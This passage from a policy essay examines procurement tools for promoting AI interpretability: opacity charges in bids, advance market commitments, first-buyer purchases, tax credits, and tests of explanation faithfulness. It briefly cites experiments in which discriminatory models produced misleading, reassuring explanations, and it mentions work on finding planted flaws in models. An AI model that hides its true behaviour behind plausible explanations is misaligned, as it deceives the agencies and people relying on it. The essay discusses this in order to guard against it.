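| 10% | 3% | $11.0 million and $11.1 million | Opaque |

If the opaque system carries a 10% charge, a 2% charge on its rival is enough to reverse the result. Nobody can currently measure interpretability that precisely, and the losing bidder would have good grounds to challenge the rating.

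The losing bidder could also win without doing any research. If it cut its price by about $190,000, to $9.81 million, the 10% charge would bring its bid to $10.79 million, which would be low enough to win. A preference therefore encourages research only if making the system more interpretable costs less than cutting the price. It would have more effect if many agencies applied the same charge, because a company could spread the cost of the research over all its contracts but would have to repeat the discount in each one.

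### Promised purchases, first customers and tax credits

The memo's other measures could help tools that aren't ready for an ordinary contract. Under an advance market commitment, for example, a government might promise to buy 20 licences at $700,000 each if someone builds a tool that finds hidden flaws in language models and meets a set standard. If developing the tool costs $6 million and has a 50% chance of success, and supplying copies costs almost nothing, a company would gain $1 million on average:

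0.5 × $14 million − $6 million = $1 million

If the promise were worth less than $12 million, the company would lose money on average unless it expected other customers. The government pays only if the company succeeds, and unlike the sponsor of a prize, it then gets a working product that its agencies can use.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, made a similar proposal to the White House in 2025. Defence and intelligence agencies would specify the kinds of interpretability they need, and the government would then commit to buying solutions that meet those criteria. This order is sensible because agencies know which decisions they have to justify. The institute didn't supply the criteria.

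In *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, also for the Federation of American Scientists, Kraprayoon (2025) recommends advance market commitments where "clear, well-defined technical milestones are achievable", as in secure computing for training large models. For more basic research, Kraprayoon recommends fast grants. Finding planted flaws in a model has clear milestones, as the image-model competition showed, but explaining a language model's reasoning in general does not. By that standard, most interpretability research still suits grants better than advance market commitments.

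A buyer of first resort purchases a new product before there is much of a private market for it. The Federation of American Scientists memo suggests that agencies do this for interpretability platforms such as Goodfire's, which are tools for examining models. Early sales give a young company income and let it see how its tool performs in real work. But the agency buys the tool before there is much evidence that it works. The agency can limit this risk by signing short contracts and renewing them only if the tool has found problems that agency staff could confirm.

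Tax credits leave the choice of research to companies. The memo proposes credits for doing or funding interpretability research and for adopting interpretable systems. Suppose the research credit is 20% and a company that had planned to spend $4 million on interpretability spends $5 million because of it. Its tax bill falls by $1 million, so the government pays for all the extra research and the company's net spending stays at $4 million. Companies would also have a reason to relabel ordinary debugging as interpretability. A start-up with no profits owes little tax, so it benefits only if it can save the credit for later years or receive it in cash.

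The credit for adopters comes closer to rewarding a result, because a bank would get it for using a model that people can understand. But the tax authority would have to decide which models qualify. If a SHAP chart were enough, almost every bank could claim the credit without changing its model.

### Buying without an agreed measure

All these measures except the research credit require a way to tell which systems or tools are good enough. The memo proposes developing standard metrics and benchmarks, perhaps at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement, but says this may be premature. Bau and colleagues had already proposed a NIST working group on the subject. The memo also predicts that the government-funded research it recommends will improve measurement. Some of that research would take place under agreements in which agencies, AI companies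 and interpretability researchers attack high-stakes systems together and repair the weaknesses they find.

This answer is reasonable for the long term, but it means the purchasing preference should come after the research. If agencies applied it now, they would probably rate what is easy to count, such as pages of documentation or the number of charts a product can draw, and companies would compete to produce more of them. The charts could mislead agencies, since the discriminatory models in Slack and colleagues' experiments usually produced reassuring ones.

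Each agency could test whether a system gives the explanations that its own work requires, and so may not need a general ranking. For the benefits system, the agency could ask each bidder to explain 500 past decisions by stating a change that would have reversed each one. It would then enter each change and count how often the decision reversed. If the opaque system's explanations were right 70% of the time and the other system's 98%, the agency could base the charges on those figures, or reject any system below 95%. It should choose the cases itself and keep them secret until the test so bidders can't prepare for them.

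This test rewards true explanations, and it works on any system that turns a claimant's details into a decision. An agency would need a separate test on people to find out whether claimants understand the explanations. The test would be much harder to run on a system that writes long reports, because an agency can't easily define what counts as a small change to the input or a reversed result.

An agency that cares about several qualities can score each one separately. The European Commission has taken this approach to the risks that AI research poses to people's rights. According to Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, its method uses four levels of likelihood and severity for each right and doesn't average across rights. A purchasing rule could similarly set separate minimums for faithfulness and clarity, so that a bidder couldn't make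 up for false explanations by writing them clearly.

No government appears to have adopted the memo's opacity charge or created an advance market commitment, first-buyer scheme or tax credit specifically for interpretability. The White House's AI Action Plan endorsed investment in the field but provided no money, and S. 3336, the Senate bill on prizes, hasn't passed.
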